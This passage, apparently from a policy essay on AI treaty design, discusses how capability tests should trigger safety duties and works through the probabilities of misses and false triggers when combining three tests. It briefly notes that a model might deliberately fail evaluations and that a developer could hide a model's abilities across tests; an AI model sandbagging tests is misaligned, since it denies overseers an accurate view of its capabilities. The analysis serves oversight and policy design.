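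Requiring proof of safety can also keep a duty in force indefinitely. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly set an upper limit on its abilities. The model did too well for METR to set a limit, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to set one with tests alone. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes made poor choices on open-ended work. A rule that accepted only tests would have stopped the model, while one that allowed expert judgement might have let it continue.

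That outcome is easier to accept when the duty is light. Anthropic could treat Opus 4 as potentially dangerous because it could apply the level 3 safeguards at what it called reasonable cost. A ban on further training of any model that can't be ruled out as dangerous would probably cover most leading models, since Anthropic's models already pass most quick biology tests.

### Combining three tests

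A single test is a weak basis for a heavy treaty obligation, and two reasonable measures can disagree. In Anthropic's August report, an unreleased model called Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's capability index, or about a month of progress by Mowshowitz's estimate. On a test of how well it could replace the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it a full range of general skills.

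Suppose a treaty uses three tests of the same danger, and each misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three miss it with probability:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

A rule under which any one test triggers the duty therefore misses only 0.8% of dangerous models. If two of the three tests must agree, the duty fails to begin when exactly two tests miss the model or when all three do. There are three ways to choose the two tests that miss it:

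3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104, or 10.4%

False triggers, by contrast, become less likely when more tests must agree. If each of three tests independently has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the probability that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. The probability that at least two do is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Which rule is better depends on how common dangerous models are. Switching from "two of three" to "any one" prevents 9.6 misses per 100 dangerous models and adds 24.3 false triggers per 100 harmless ones. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false trigger, the two rules do equally well when about 2.5% of the tested models are dangerous. Above that share, "any one" does less harm.

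These figures assume that the tests make mistakes independently. Real tests often share weaknesses, because they may come from the same designer or use the same agent software, and a model that deliberately fails one may fail all three. Suppose 10% of dangerous models have an ability that all three tests miss, and each test also misses 11.1% of the remaining dangerous models, independently of the others. Each test's overall miss rate is then still 20%. Suppose also that something harmless, such as training for defensive security work, makes 5% of harmless models trigger all three tests, while each test's overall false-trigger rate stays at 10%.

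| Rule | Misses if errors are independent | False triggers if errors are independent | Misses with shared errors | False triggers with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 10.1% | 19.2% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 5.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% | 36.8% | 5.0% |

Shared errors weaken the main advantage of each rule. The "any one" rule is meant to prevent misses, but shared errors make it miss over 12 times as many dangerous models. They also roughly double false triggers under the "two of three" rule, which is meant to prevent them. If the tests always made the same mistakes, all the rules would perform like a single test.

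The parties can't measure this correlation directly, because nobody knows for certain which models are dangerous, but they can make shared errors less likely by choosing different kinds of evidence. Three sets of security puzzles from one institute would add little to Test T. A better combination might be Test T, a simulated network attack designed by someone else, and an inspection of the work the developer's staff give the model. These could still share an error, because a developer could hide a model's ability in all three.

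Requiring two tests to agree makes sense only if both measure the same danger. If one test covers cyberattacks, another biological weapons and a third AI research, a model that could help cause a pandemic might reach the threshold only on the biology test. When the tests cover different dangers, each should trigger its own duty.

A treaty that used three tests for one danger could set different rules for different duties. One high score would trigger a review, and two would halt training unless the developer rebutted the presumption. If the tests' errors were independent, 27.1% of harmless models would face at least a review, but only 2.8% would have to stop. Among dangerous models, 89.6% would have to stop, 9.6% would face only a review, and 0.8% would face neither. If the secretariat tested 20 harmless models a year, it would review about five of them unnecessarily. If each review were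 the size of METR's assessment, that would take about three people a year.
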